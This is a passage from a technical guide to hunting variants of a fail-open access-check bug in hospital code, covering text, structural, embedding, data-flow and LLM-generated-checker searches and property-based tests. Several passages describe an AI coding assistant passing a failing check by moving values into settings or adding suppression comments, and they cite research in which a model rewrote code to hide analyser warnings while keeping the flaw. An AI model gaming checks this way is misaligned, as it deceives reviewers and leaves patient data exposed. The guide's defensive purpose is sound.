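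The table can't rule out that the 20 unattributed clinical functions are unlabelled work by the assistant, which would also explain the similar rates. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) has the same weakness on a larger scale, because it identified 48,563 agent commits from their author and co-author lines and treated all other commits as non-agent. Unlabelled agent work in the non-agent group tends to make the two groups look more alike than they are.

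To separate the two explanations, the auditor needs some functions that people certainly wrote. Code from before the hospital adopted any assistant qualifies, but people's habits change. Horikawa and colleagues found that human commits had grown longer and larger since 2020, and recommend comparing agents with people from the same period. It is better to ask developers about the 20 functions and check any surviving session logs. If people wrote them all, the missing rule becomes the more likely cause, though 20 functions are too few to settle it.

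### Using provenance to set the order

The auditor can start the search despite this uncertainty, using provenance to set the reading order. Provenance is too patchy to justify skipping any code. The seed was in a clinical check that the assistant wrote, so the auditor should begin with the 90 attributed clinical functions, which contain 29 of the 38 defects. The 20 unattributed clinical functions come next and contain six more. The 90 billing functions come last and contain the other three.

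An auditor who read only the 120 functions attributed to the assistant would miss eight defects, six of them in clinical records. Reading the other 80 functions takes less than seven hours at five minutes each, and it also covers code that colleagues copied from the assistant or that another model wrote with the same failure pattern.

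## Searching code by text, structure and meaning

The hospital's auditor can spend about 17 hours reading all 200 functions that call the policy service. At a company with 20,000 such functions, reading them all would take about 1,700 hours, so the auditor has to search for the defect and read only the results. Even the hospital's auditor needs a search to find the 200 functions. An auditor can search code by its text, its structure, or an estimate of its meaning.

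### Text search

A text search takes a string or a regular expression (a notation for patterns of characters) and returns every line that matches. The usual tool, grep, works on any language and even on code that doesn't run. This command lists every handler for the policy service's error, with the three lines that follow it:

```
grep -rn -A 3 "except PolicyServiceError" --include="*.py" .
```

In the hospital's code it prints roughly the same 70 handlers that the auditor's widest pattern matched.

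Text search works best when the faulty code has to use a distinctive name. Zheng and colleagues started from a known flaw in the editor VS Code, which kept shell settings in a temporary directory that other users of the computer could write to. They searched for `os.tmpdir()`, the call that returns this directory, and found that VS Code also stored a private key there. VS Code deleted the key after use, but a script running in the background could steal it first in over 80% of attempts.

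Text search is unreliable when a defect depends on how lines fit together. A search for `return True` finds every function that contains that line, even outside a handler. A longer expression can require `return True` on the line directly after `except`, but it then misses the defect if a comment separates the two lines. Comments also cause false alarms. In an example from the programming site DZone, a comment makes a regular expression flag an adjacent handler that correctly returns `False`. A search for `policy.ask` may also find nothing in a file that imports it under another name.

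### Structural search

Structural search avoids these problems by working on a syntax tree, which represents how the parts of a program nest inside each other. The tree for variant A looks roughly like this:

```
function can_read_record
└─ try
   ├─ body
   │  └─ return
   │     └─ ==
   │        ├─ call policy.ask(user, "read", record)
   │        └─ "allow"
   └─ handler for PolicyServiceError
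      └─ return True
```

Spacing and comments don't affect a search of the syntax tree, and a tool can find code by its position in the tree, such as a `return True` inside a handler. The auditor writes a pattern that resembles code, and the tool returns the code that matches.

Semgrep also matches some code that is written differently but means the same. According to its *Rule pattern syntax*, a pattern that names a function also matches that function when it is imported under another name, and a pattern that contains a fixed value also matches a constant with that value.

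Two similar tools, ast-grep and Coccinelle, suit other jobs. Ast-grep's *Rule Object Reference* explains that a pattern matches a single node, or one element of the tree. Variant B involves two nodes, the `try` statement and the `return` after it, so an ast-grep rule would need an extra condition on their relative position. Coccinelle works on C, so it can't search the hospital's Python. Its patterns look like a patch, with minus signs on lines to remove and plus signs on lines to add, so Linux kernel developers can use one file to find a mistake and correct it everywhere.

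### A rule for variants A and B

The Semgrep rule below has one pattern for each variant:

```yaml
rules:
  - id: access-check-fails-open
    languages: [python]
    severity: HIGH
    message: Refuse access when the policy service does not answer.
    pattern-either:
      - pattern: |
          try:
              ...
          except PolicyServiceError:
              ...
              return True
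      - patterns:
          - pattern: |
              try:
                  ...
                  $OK = <... policy.ask(...) ...>
                  ...
              except PolicyServiceError as $ERR:
                  ...
              ...
              return $OK
```

From top to bottom, the lines work as follows:

| Line | Effect |
|---|---|
| `id`, `languages`, `severity`, `message` | Name the rule, limit it to Python, set its urgency and give the text that developers will see |
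| `pattern-either` | Accepts code that fits either of the two patterns below it |
| `try:` and `...` | A `try` block with any statements in it |
| `except PolicyServiceError:` | A handler for the policy service's error |
| `...` and `return True` | Any statements, or none, and then the grant of access. This completes variant A |
| `patterns` | Requires every condition in the list below it, which so far has only one |
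| `$OK = <... policy.ask(...) ...>` | `$OK` stands for any variable. The symbols around `policy.ask(...)` allow the call to be part of a longer expression, such as a comparison with "allow" |
| `except PolicyServiceError as $ERR:` and `...` | A handler that gives the error a name and then does anything at all |
| `...` and `return $OK` | Later, the function returns the variable that received the answer. This completes variant B |

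Suppose the rule matches 30 places in the hospital's code, and 21 of them are real defects, 8 like variant A and 13 like variant B. One of the nine false alarms is the function `policy_service_is_down`, which correctly returns `True` when the service fails. The other eight look like variant B but refuse access. Six of them start with `allowed = False`, and two set `allowed` to `False` in the handler.

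The auditor can remove those eight by adding two conditions to the end of the `patterns` list:

```yaml
          - pattern-not-inside: |
              $OK = False
              ...
              return $OK
          - pattern-not: |
              try:
                  ...
              except PolicyServiceError as $ERR:
                  ...
                  $OK = False
                  ...
              ...
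              return $OK
```

The conditions use different operators because `pattern-not` removes a match only if the excluded pattern covers the same range of code, according to Semgrep's advice on failed exclusions. The second condition runs from `try` to `return`, exactly like the pattern for variant B. The first starts earlier, at the line that sets the variable, so with `pattern-not` it would remove nothing. The first condition also can't replace the second, because Semgrep's `...` doesn't extend from an inner block to an outer one, so it can't connect an assignment inside the handler to the `return` outside it.

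The rule now matches 22 places, and 21 of them are real. The auditor can leave the remaining false alarm alone, since anyone who reads the function's name will dismiss it.

Every filter can also hide a defect. For example, a function that starts with `allowed = False` but sets `allowed = True` in its handler fails open. The original rule would have found it, but the first condition removes it. Before relying on a filter, the auditor should write a small faulty example of each possible mistake on the list and check that the rule still finds it.

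### Why variants C and D escape

The rule's precision is 95%, but it finds only 21 of the hospital's 40 defects.

The rule misses variant C. `can_edit_prescription` contains no `try` block. The helper it calls, `ask_or_default`, has one, but the handler returns `settings.POLICY_FALLBACK`, and the rule matches `True`. Semgrep's handling of constants doesn't help, because the constant's value is the string "allow". A broader pattern could find the helper, but it wouldn't report the functions that rely on it.

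Variant D again escapes detection because it has no handler and calls `policy.ask_with_timeout`, so it still needs its own rule.

### CodeQL

CodeQL turns a codebase into a database of its functions, calls, types and the connections between them. The auditor can then query it for, say, every function that calls `ask_or_default`. That would find variant C once the auditor knows the helper is faulty. Google's *Finding Bugs in Chrome with CodeQL* recommends the tool for variant analysis because it allows far more sophisticated analysis than grep. CodeQL can also trace how a value moves through a program.

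CodeQL takes more time and skill than Semgrep. For a language such as C++, it normally has to observe the program being compiled. Zheng and colleagues say that compiling and scanning Chromium with this kind of tool takes more than six hours on a desktop computer. *DNA* (2026), a project that generates CodeQL queries with a language model, describes writing good queries as a specialist skill. It starts from a published vulnerability and its patch, and uses compiler error messages to correct queries in which the model has used names that don't exist. A query that compiles may still search for the wrong thing, so the auditor should check that it finds the seed.

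Ready-made queries are no substitute. GitHub's *Empty except* describes a CodeQL query for Python handlers that ignore an error, which it warns can cause a security vulnerability. But the query looks for empty handlers, and none of the four variants has one. The handler in variant B is non-empty because it has a single line that writes to the log.

### GRAPE's scan of Chromium

GRAPE shows that structural search can work on a very large codebase. It extends Semgrep with patterns based on the four-part description of a bug (context, assumption, violation and abuse). Zheng and colleagues ran all their patterns over Chromium's 46 million lines in 12 minutes on a desktop computer. They report 24 new bugs in total, three of them in VS Code and a related Microsoft program, Azure Data Studio. The bugs had been in the code for an average of 5.2 years.

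GRAPE first searches for the violation, then keeps only the places where an abuse appears to follow. The second step cut the false alarms in Chromium from 168 to 23:

| Search of Chromium | Places flagged | Real bugs | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation only | 194 | 26 | 168 | 13% |
| Violation followed by abuse | 49 | 26 | 23 | 53% |

The paper's introduction presents this as an improvement over regular expressions, but the detailed results compare GRAPE with and without its second step, the filter. They therefore show how much the filter helps, not whether structural search is better than grep. Most of the gain came from one pattern, for windows and menus that the browser destroys unexpectedly, where false alarms fell from 143 to 20. The filter changed nothing for two of the five Chromium patterns. Ruling out the 23 remaining false alarms by hand took less than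 two hours.

GRAPE is fast because it doesn't compile the code and mostly compares names as text. As a result, it treats functions with the same name as the same function. This caused four of the 23 false alarms, including one where a harmless `HandleKeyEvent` in the code for suggesting emoji shared its name with a dangerous function elsewhere. In another ten, the code was already safe in a way the query didn't detect.

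It's harder to know what GRAPE missed. Zheng and colleagues rate its false negatives as "medium". They checked that it could find all the known variants in Chromium's bug tracker when given an earlier report, but that test can't show how many unknown variants remain.

One of GRAPE's queries gets its list of dangerous functions from the codebase itself. It looks for places where a developer has checked that an object still exists after a function call, since the check suggests that the call can destroy the object. It then finds calls to the same functions that lack such a check. Zheng and colleagues have published their queries, which an auditor can adapt to any tool that can search syntax trees and match variable names.

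The same idea could find variant D. If one developer at the hospital wrote `if answer is None: return False` after calling `policy.ask_with_timeout`, that line shows that the function can return `None`. Every caller without such a check is then a candidate. The method fails if no caller has the check, which is a real risk when one assistant wrote most of them.

### Search by embedding

Text and structural search require the auditor to guess what the faulty code looks like, but embedding search doesn't. An embedding model is a neural network trained to convert pieces of code into vectors (lists of numbers) so that related pieces have similar vectors. The auditor supplies a function or an English description, and the search ranks every function in the codebase by how similar its vector is to the query's.

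The usual measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors number by number and adds the products. The bottom multiplies their lengths. A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the vector for variant A is (4, 3), which has a length of 5. Variant B's vector is (3, 4), also with a length of 5, so their similarity is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. With other invented vectors, the ranking might be:

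| Function | Vector | Similarity to variant A |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of A that safely returns `False` | (12, 5) | 63/65 = 0.97 |
| Variant B | (3, 4) | 24/25 = 0.96 |
| Variant D | (5, 0) | 20/25 = 0.80 |

The safe function comes first because it differs from variant A by one word. Recent measurements suggest this is a problem for audits, even though the best models are very good at recognising code that does the same job.

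*Lost in the Latent Space* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on solutions to 3,712 programming-contest problems, each solved in C++, Java and Python. Given a solution in one language, the model had to find a solution to the same problem in another. The best model, CodeR, had a correct match among its top ten results 99.6% of the time, and the worst, UniXcoder, only 12.6%. Models that were good at this tended to be poor at finding other code by the same author. An auditor should therefore test a model on known variants of the failure pattern before trusting its ranking.

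Sun and colleagues also rewrote 300 short programs without changing what they did and measured how far the vectors moved. Changes to loops and conditions generally moved them least, while moving code into or out of helper functions, or adding code that does nothing, moved them most. If the same holds for defects, variant C would be harder to find than B, because C's mistake is in a helper.

These tests concern code with the same purpose, but variants of a mistake may occur in code with different purposes. *Recall Before Rerank* (2026) cites earlier evidence that deep learning beats rule-based matching when similar code shares few words. This evidence is also of limited relevance, because similar code doesn't necessarily contain the same mistake.

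Kapoor and Khan (2026) tested more directly whether embeddings can distinguish working code from faulty code in *ExecRetrieval*. They collected 939 Python functions and made up to four faulty copies of each, usually with one small edit. They ran tests to confirm that the originals worked and the copies didn't, then gave 23 embedding set-ups an English description of each function. The best set-up ranked the working version first in 33.1% of cases, compared with about 20% for a random choice among five versions. With the faulty copies removed, it did so in 99.3% of cases.

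Larger faults were no easier to detect. When Kapoor and Khan combined two to four edits in one function, the models they tested confused the versions about as often. Copies missing a check for an unusual case, the type of fault closest to the hospital's defect, misled the models slightly less than copies with other faults, but still scored at least as high as the working version 39% of the time. The faults were artificial and the functions self-contained, so the exact rates may not apply to a real codebase.

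Embedding search is therefore useful for finding code on the right topic, but poor at telling faulty code from safe code. In Kapoor and Khan's test, the best models always ranked the working version in their top ten, while a standard method of ranking by shared words did so 42% of the time. The hospital's auditor could search for "a function that decides whether a user may see a record" and find `record_is_visible`, which the earlier search by name would miss. Someone would still have to read the results and decide where to stop, because the ranked list includes every function in the codebase.

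### Turning the rule into a permanent check

Once the hospital has fixed the defects, the same rule can stop the assistant from reintroducing them. Trail of Bits ends its guide with this step. Most teams have a continuous integration server, which tests each proposed change before it joins the main code. The hospital can add one command to it:

```
semgrep scan --config access-check.yaml --error
```

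The `--error` option makes the command fail if the rule matches anything, which blocks the change. Zheng and colleagues provide some evidence that rerunning old patterns is worthwhile. One of GRAPE's patterns found a bug that developers had introduced after the version of Chromium the researchers first scanned.

The rule needs tests of its own, because someone will eventually edit it. Semgrep's *Rule structure syntax* shows how to mark examples with comments, using `ruleid` where the rule must match and `ok` where it must not:

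```python
def can_read_record(user, record):
    # ruleid: access-check-fails-open
    try:
        return policy.ask(user, "read", record) == "allow"
    except PolicyServiceError:
        return True

def can_print_record(user, record):
    allowed = False
    # ok: access-check-fails-open
    try:
        allowed = policy.ask(user, "print", record) == "allow"
    except PolicyServiceError as err:
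        log.warning("Policy service failed: %s", err)
    return allowed
```

The remaining false alarm, `policy_service_is_down`, would now block every change. A developer can exempt it with the comment `# nosemgrep`, but the assistant can add the same comment to a real defect. The hospital should require a person to approve each new exemption.

The check will let through new copies of variants C and D, and some code similar to A. If the assistant writes `except Exception:`, which catches every ordinary error, the function still fails open but the rule doesn't match. The same happens if a developer renames `PolicyServiceError` without updating the rule, and the check then passes every time, just as it would if the code were safe.

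When the check fails, an assistant may also change the code just enough to pass it, for instance by moving `True` into a settings file. That would turn variant A into something like variant C, which is harder to find. The rule's message includes an instruction to refuse access, which makes a proper fix more likely, but a reviewer should still look at how the assistant made the check pass.

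## Following values through the program

Data-flow analysis works out, without running the program, which values could reach each point in the code. It can find variant C, which the Semgrep rule missed, by following the fallback value from the helper to the function that grants access.

### Control-flow graphs, facts and equations

An analyser first turns the code into a control-flow graph, whose nodes are steps of the program and whose arrows show which step can come next. For variant C, with the helper's steps written out in place of the call, the graph looks like this:

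```
prescriptions.py       1  call ask_or_default
                                 |
policy_helpers.py      2  call policy.ask
                          /             \
                   reply arrives     error raised
                        /                 \
        3  result = the reply      4  result = POLICY_FALLBACK
                        \                 /
                       5  return result
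                                 |
prescriptions.py       6  decision = (result == "allow")
```

The analyser then attaches facts to each node, which in this example record where the current value of `result` came from. REPLY means the policy service supplied the value, and FALLBACK means the handler supplied it after the check failed. FALLBACK is the source the auditor wants to trace, and the access decision at node 6 is the sink, where the fallback value does harm.

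Every node has a set IN, the facts that may be true just before it runs, and a set OUT, the facts that may be true just after. Two equations connect them:

IN(n) = the union of OUT(p) for every predecessor p of n

OUT(n) = gen(n) ∪ (IN(n) − kill(n))

A predecessor is a node with an arrow leading to n. The set gen(n) holds the facts that n creates, and kill(n) holds those it makes untrue. Node 3 overwrites `result` with the reply, so it creates REPLY and removes FALLBACK. Node 4 does the opposite. The other nodes don't change `result`, so their OUT equals their IN. Two routes meet at node 5, and the union keeps the facts from both because the program could take either.

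Each set depends on others, so the analyser solves the equations by repetition. It starts with every set empty and every node on a worklist. It takes a node off the list and computes its IN and OUT. If OUT has changed, it puts the node's successors back on the list, unless they are still waiting there. It stops when the list is empty. The order of the nodes affects how long this takes but not the final answer. Suppose the analyser follows the successful route first:

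| Turn | Node | IN | OUT | Put back on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | empty | empty | – |
| 2 | 2 | empty | empty | – |
| 3 | 3 | empty | REPLY | – |
| 4 | 5 | REPLY | REPLY | – |
| 5 | 6 | REPLY | REPLY | – |
| 6 | 4 | empty | FALLBACK | 5 |
| 7 | 5 | REPLY, FALLBACK | REPLY, FALLBACK | 6 |
| 8 | 6 | REPLY, FALLBACK | REPLY, FALLBACK | – |

After turn 5, the decision seems to rest on a genuine reply, so an analyser that stopped there would wrongly report a defective function as sound. Turn 6 adds the handler, and FALLBACK reaches the decision at turn 8. The process always ends because the sets only grow and the number of possible facts is finite. A loop, such as code that retries the policy service, only returns some nodes to the list more often.

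The result makes `can_edit_prescription` a candidate but doesn't yet confirm a defect, because the facts record where a value came from, not what it is. If `POLICY_FALLBACK` were "deny", FALLBACK would still reach node 6, but the function would be safe.

### Taint tracking

Security tools mostly use a form of data-flow analysis called taint tracking. The tool marks every value from a source as tainted and spreads the mark to anything the program computes from it. At node 6, for example, `decision` becomes tainted because `result` is. A sanitiser is a step that makes a tainted value safe, and tracking stops there. In typical examples from *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (Cao, Ding and Xu, 2026), the source is a field in a web request, and the sink is a function that reads a file or runs a command.

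*IRIS* (Li, Dutta and Naik, 2024) defines the task on a graph. The tool reports a source and a sink if the graph has a path from the source to the sink that contains no sanitiser.

In the hospital, the sink is the value that an access check returns. The sources are values that stand in for a missing answer, and each variant has a different one:

| Variant | Source | Route to the access decision |
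|---|---|---|
| A | `True` in the handler | The function returns it directly |
| B | `True` assigned before the call | The error prevents the new assignment, so `allowed` keeps its old value |
| C | `POLICY_FALLBACK` in the helper's handler | The helper returns it to another file, which compares it with "allow" |
| D | `None` from `policy.ask_with_timeout` | The function compares it with "deny" |

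A step can sanitise values from one source but not from another. Comparing an answer with "allow" makes `None` harmless, because the two don't match, but it lets variant C's fallback through. If an auditor lists this comparison as a sanitiser to reduce false alarms about timeouts, that will also hide variant C.

### Calls between functions

Writing out the helper's steps inside its caller works for one small function, but in a large program it would produce an enormous graph, because helpers call other helpers. Analysers can instead compute a summary of each function once, such as "`ask_or_default` may return a fallback value", and apply it wherever the program calls that function. This helps an audit greatly because, once the tool has the source of the fallback value in the helper, it reports every function that relies on the helper, including those in files that nobody thought to open.

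A cruder method connects all callers to a single copy of the helper. A tainted value from one caller can then appear to return to another, which causes false alarms.

Analysers usually don't read the code of outside libraries. They rely on summaries written by hand, and Cao and colleagues explain that analysers treat a call without a summary as passing nothing on. The analyser then loses track of the value, even though the value carries on when the program runs.

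The trail can also break inside the hospital's own system:

- **Reflection.** A program can choose a function by name while it runs, as in `getattr(policy, "ask_" + mode)`. The analyser may have no way to tell which function this will be, so it can't draw the arrow.
- **Configuration.** If the hospital moves `POLICY_FALLBACK` into a setting on each server, the analyser can still trace the flow from the handler, but the value is no longer in the code. It might be "deny" on the test server and "allow" on the real one.
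- **Queues and other services.** One program may put its access decision on a message queue for another to collect, or send it over the network. Nothing in either program's code connects the two ends.

An auditor who knows about such a gap can bridge it by declaring the write to the queue a sink and the read from it a source, but the analysis gives no warning about gaps the auditor doesn't know about.

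### Why most tools give up soundness

An analysis is sound if it reports every defect of the kind it looks for, however the program runs. To be sound, a tool must assume the worst wherever it can't trace a value. It must assume that a function chosen by name could be any function, and that a message from a queue could hold any value. In a large program, this would flag so much code that nobody would read the report. Cao and colleagues say the usual design deliberately gives up soundness to reduce false alarms and handle large programs. An empty report from such a tool therefore doesn't show that the code is free of the defects it looks for.

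A missing warning also doesn't prove that the defect has been fixed. Cao and colleagues started from 172 flows that CodeQL detects in real vulnerabilities in JavaScript packages. They gave a language model each warning and asked it to rewrite one function along the flow so that the change looked like plausible maintenance but kept the flaw. With three attempts per flow, the warning disappeared in 26% of cases although the vulnerability remained. Of those rewrites that could be tested on a second analyser with a different design, 74% also avoided a warning there. When the same model refactored the same functions without being shown the warning, no warnings disappeared. Routine tidying therefore seems unlikely to hide a defect, but an assistant that edits code until the scan reports no warnings might.

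### How many known defects analysers find

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, tested 11 tools on 265 known vulnerabilities, 110 in C and C++ and 155 in Java. The conventional analysers, running their standard rules, missed most of them:

| Tool | C and C++ | Java |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 15 of 110 (14%) | 22 of 155 (14%) |
| SpotBugs | Not applicable | 23 of 155 (15%) |
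| Semgrep | 0 of 110 | 7 of 105 (7%) |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 0 of 110 | Not applicable |

Two general coding agents did much better. OpenAI's Codex found 165 of the 265 and Claude Code found 192, using models that their makers have since replaced. The vulnerabilities were already public, so the models' training data may have included some of the fixes.

Much of the analysers' poor recall comes from missing information about a project's own functions. In one experiment, Li, Jiang and colleagues took 50 memory leaks, where a program reserves memory and never releases it, and gave the tools the names of the functions in each project that reserve and release memory. CodeQL's detections rose from 3 to 28, and Claude Code's from 40 to 48. CodeQL still missed 22 leaks, partly because its queries don't handle memory stored inside larger objects well. The hospital's auditor can similarly give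 the analyser the information it needs to find variant D by specifying that `policy.ask_with_timeout` can return `None`.

The same kind of missing information also causes false alarms. CodeQL raised 6,345 warnings on gpac, a multimedia project, and 4,827 of them concerned functions that never return an empty value under the project's conventions. Across current versions of 24 projects and modules, 86% of CodeQL's sampled warnings were false in C and C++, and 77% in Java. Codex had the lowest false-alarm rates, at 9% and 32%, but it also labelled the warnings, including its own. The researchers checked 621 of its labels by hand and agreed with 94%.

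In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, Liu and Böhme (2026) examined 50 recent vulnerabilities and judged that 21 could not be expressed as general static-analysis patterns. One of the 50 was in PublicCMS, a system for running websites, where a function cancelled a payment after checking that it belonged to the right site, but not that it belonged to the user. A general tool cannot distinguish these two permissions. However, an auditor can write a rule for one codebase, such as "every function that changes a record must first call an access check on that record".

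### Models that label sources and sinks

Someone has to list the sources and sinks, and nobody has done this for most library functions. IRIS, the tool that Li, Dutta and Naik built for Java, uses a language model to fill in the list. CodeQL first collects the external functions a project calls and the inputs to the project's own public functions. The model labels these as sources or sinks for one type of flaw. CodeQL then searches for paths between them, and the model checks the code along each path and discards the paths it classifies as harmless.

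In cron-utils, a library for handling schedules, a user's text could pass through an error message into a function that runs part of the message as code. CodeQL alone missed this because it had no entry for that function. With the model's labels, CodeQL reported eight paths. The model then discarded five false alarms and kept the real flaw.

The researchers tested IRIS on 120 Java projects with one known vulnerability each. With GPT-4, it found 55 of the vulnerabilities, while CodeQL alone found 27. On average, 85% of the paths IRIS reported in a project did not match the known flaw, compared with 90% for CodeQL. These rates overstate false alarms, because a path can be a real flaw that nobody has recorded. When the researchers read 50 of IRIS's alarms, they considered 27 plausible, a false-alarm rate of 46%. IRIS also found four new vulnerabilities in the latest versions of 30 projects.

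The gain depended on having both kinds of label. With the model's sinks and CodeQL's own sources, the total was only 24.

Later results are less favourable. Li, Jiang and colleagues reran IRIS on 105 of the same vulnerabilities. It found 43 with GPT-4 and only 33 with the newer GPT-5.4, although the number of warnings also fell from 801 to 443. Two general agents, Codex and Claude Code, found 60 and 82. On current projects, 98% of the sampled warnings from IRIS with GPT-4 were false. Large files did not hamper IRIS, but the general agents tended to miss vulnerabilities in longer files because they search and read the source directly.

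*QLCoder* (2025) points out that IRIS also depends on a limited set of query templates. QLCoder instead has a model write the entire CodeQL query. According to *Less Is More* (2026), all of QLCoder's queries compiled and 53.4% succeeded on a version of the IRIS benchmark. IRIS receives only a type of flaw, whereas QLCoder, as *ARQ* (2026) explains, starts from the published details of a known vulnerability. That makes its task closer to an audit that starts from a seed. ARQ improves an existing query for C or C++ by testing it on small programs whose behaviour it has confirmed by running them.

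### Models that write a checker from a past fix

A model can also write the checker once and leave the search to an ordinary analyser. *KNighter* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) did this for the Linux kernel. `devm_kzalloc`, a kernel function that reserves memory, appears more than 7,000 times in about 5,400 files. Asking a model to read every use would be very expensive, whereas a finished checker needs only ordinary computing time.

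KNighter starts from a patch that fixed a bug. A model describes the bug, plans a way to detect it and writes a checker for the Clang Static Analyzer. If the checker doesn't compile, the model repairs it using the error messages. KNighter then runs the checker on the affected files before and after the fix, and keeps it only if the fixed version produces fewer warnings. Each checker that KNighter keeps scans the whole kernel. If it produces many warnings, a model judges a sample of five, and KNighter revises the checker if more than one is false.

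The researchers obtained valid checkers for 39 of 61 patches, at about $0.24 per patch. Those checkers, together with others from 100 further patches, found 92 new bugs, which had been in the kernel for an average of 4.3 years. Developers confirmed 77 of them. Smatch, a kernel analyser with rules written by experts, found none of the bugs in the researchers' comparison.

KNighter's reported false-positive rate of 32% comes from 90 reports that a model had already judged to be real bugs, of which 61 were. In a separate sample of 79 reports that no model had filtered, only 7 were real.

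Of 273 failed attempts to generate a checker, 65 did not compile, and 207 compiled but could not tell the faulty code from the fixed code. Yi, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a different set of 39 generated kernel checkers in *Beyond Compilation Feedback*. After KNighter's own revision process, only 15 gave a warning on the original faulty code. The number rose to 23 when the model also received information from inside the analyser, such as the control-flow graph.

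Wang, Li and Li (2026), in *TyPatch*, improved on KNighter by giving the model less to write. The model produces only a short rule about the states an object can be in, and a shared analyser handles the data flow. TyPatch works on kernel code, but a similar rule for variant D might read:

| State of `answer` | What the code does | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Not tracked | Receives it from `policy.ask_with_timeout` | May be `None` |
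| May be `None` | Refuses access if it is `None` | Safe |
| May be `None` | Tests whether it differs from "deny" | Defect |

Wang and colleagues used 100 past fixes and three models to produce rules that found 559 distinct bugs in Linux, of which developers have confirmed 121. They also compared TyPatch with KNighter on the same 38 patches, before any filtering of the reports:

| Model | Tool | Reports | Real | Precision |
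|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | TyPatch | 4,584 | 214 | 4.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | KNighter | 4,804 | 15 | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | TyPatch | 1,735 | 158 | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | KNighter | 2,178 | 58 | 2.7% |

TyPatch also used about 90% less model input and output to build its rules, but more than nine in ten of its reports were false, so a person or tool still has to check them. *BUGSCOPE* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has a model examine the code itself and reports 102 Linux bugs at 91% precision.

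KNighter's checkers, based on 18 patches, found none of the 110 C and C++ vulnerabilities in a test by Li, Jiang and colleagues. The researchers attributed most of the misses to functions that the checkers didn't recognise, and a checker based on one patch will recognise few. But the test measured how well the checkers cover broad classes of flaw, while an audit has the narrower task of finding variants of one defect in one codebase.

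### Reading and testing a generated checker

For an audit, the main advantage of a generated checker is that people can inspect it. It is a single piece of code that an auditor can read, correct and run again on later versions of the codebase. A model that reads 20,000 functions produces 20,000 separate judgements, and its output for the same function may change between runs.

Reading a rule can show whether it describes the right defect. Wang and colleagues compared all 249 of TyPatch's rules with the fixes they were based on and found that 13 had changed the fix's meaning, for instance by tracking the wrong object. Those 13 rules produced 340 reports, of which only one was a real defect. Removing them would have saved little work, because all the rules together produced about 14,000 reports, and most of the false alarms came from rules that described the defect correctly.

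Known instances provide a stronger test. The hospital has four variants, each in a faulty and a corrected version, so a checker should flag the four faulty functions and none of the corrected ones. The auditor should show the model only some of the variants, perhaps A and B, and keep C and D for the test. If the model has read all four, a perfect score may mean only that it wrote a pattern for each.

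The auditor can also make altered copies of each variant. Yi and colleagues did this for a kernel bug in which a loop read one element past the end of an array. They generated 114 small programs, 58 faulty and 56 safe, with different names, array sizes and ways of writing the loop. The checker from their method classified all 114 correctly. The one from KNighter's revision process classified 56 correctly, about the same as random guessing. For variant C, useful changes would be to rename the helper, add a second helper between the two functions, and set the fallback to "deny". The last change should stop the warning.

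## Testing general properties with generated inputs and forced failures

Every search so far has examined the code without running it, and variant D has needed separate treatment each time because it looks so unlike the others. A test checks what the program does when it runs. All four variants grant access when the policy service hasn't answered, so one test can check for that behaviour everywhere.

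### Properties, generators and shrinking

Most tests are example-based. A developer picks an input and states the expected output, for instance that sorting [2, 10, 5, 4] gives [2, 4, 5, 10]. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues argue in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* that this approach is weak because a developer who doesn't think to test an unusual case probably didn't consider it when writing the code either.

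In property-based testing, the developer instead states a property that must hold for every valid input, and a library generates the inputs. Claessen and Hughes popularised the method with QuickCheck, a tool for the language Haskell, and the Hypothesis library does the same job for Python. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, write the general form as:

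for every input x: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))

Here f is the program, pre(x) means x is a valid input, and P is the property linking the input to the output. There are usually too many inputs to try them all, so a generator draws a sample of valid ones, and an oracle decides whether each result is acceptable. Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default.

When an input breaks the property, the library shrinks it by trying simpler versions and keeping any that still fail. It stops when it can't find a simpler version that fails. The developer then sees a small failing case instead of the larger random one the library found first.

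### One property for every endpoint

For the hospital, the property should be "if the policy service gives no answer, no record is returned or changed". A test that checked only for returned records would miss variant C, because a page that edits a prescription may change the record and reply only "saved".

The auditor can apply it to every endpoint, meaning every address at which the service accepts requests:

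```python
@pytest.mark.parametrize("endpoint", all_endpoints())
@settings(max_examples=100, deadline=None)
@given(user=users(), record=records(),
       failure=st.sampled_from(["refuses connection", "never replies"]))
def test_no_answer_means_no_access(endpoint, user, record, failure):
    store(record)
    with policy_service(failure):
        response = send(endpoint, user, record)
    assert record.marker not in response.text
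    assert load(record.id) == record
```

The first line repeats the test for each endpoint. The auditor writes the generators `users()` and `records()`. Every generated record contains a unique string, `marker`, that appears in the response if the record leaks. `send` builds a valid request, with a new value if the endpoint edits something. The last two lines are the oracle.

The test fails for the endpoints that reach any of the four variants. When the policy service refuses the connection, `policy.ask` raises an error, and A, B and C grant access. When the service never replies, `policy.ask_with_timeout` returns `None`, and D grants access. The test doesn't depend on finding a `try` block or a comparison with "deny", so it would also catch variants nobody has thought of. It may also find the two defects outside the 200 functions that consult the policy service, if an endpoint reaches them.

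A pass is meaningful only if the request reaches the access check. If `users()` generates people who aren't logged in, the service rejects every request before that check, and every endpoint passes. The auditor should therefore send each request again with a policy service that returns "allow", and confirm that the record now appears or changes. A person can review the endpoints where this never happens, such as the login page.

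Some leaks don't show in the response. An export endpoint might reply "accepted" and email the file later, so the test has to inspect the outgoing mail as well. Naziri and colleagues name this low observability as one of the main obstacles to such tests. They describe a test of cronie, a program that runs scheduled jobs. Cronie's output doesn't show whether it has read a line as a setting or as a job, so the test first wrote 1,000 settings, the most that cronie accepts. If cronie then read the line as another setting, it would produce an error.

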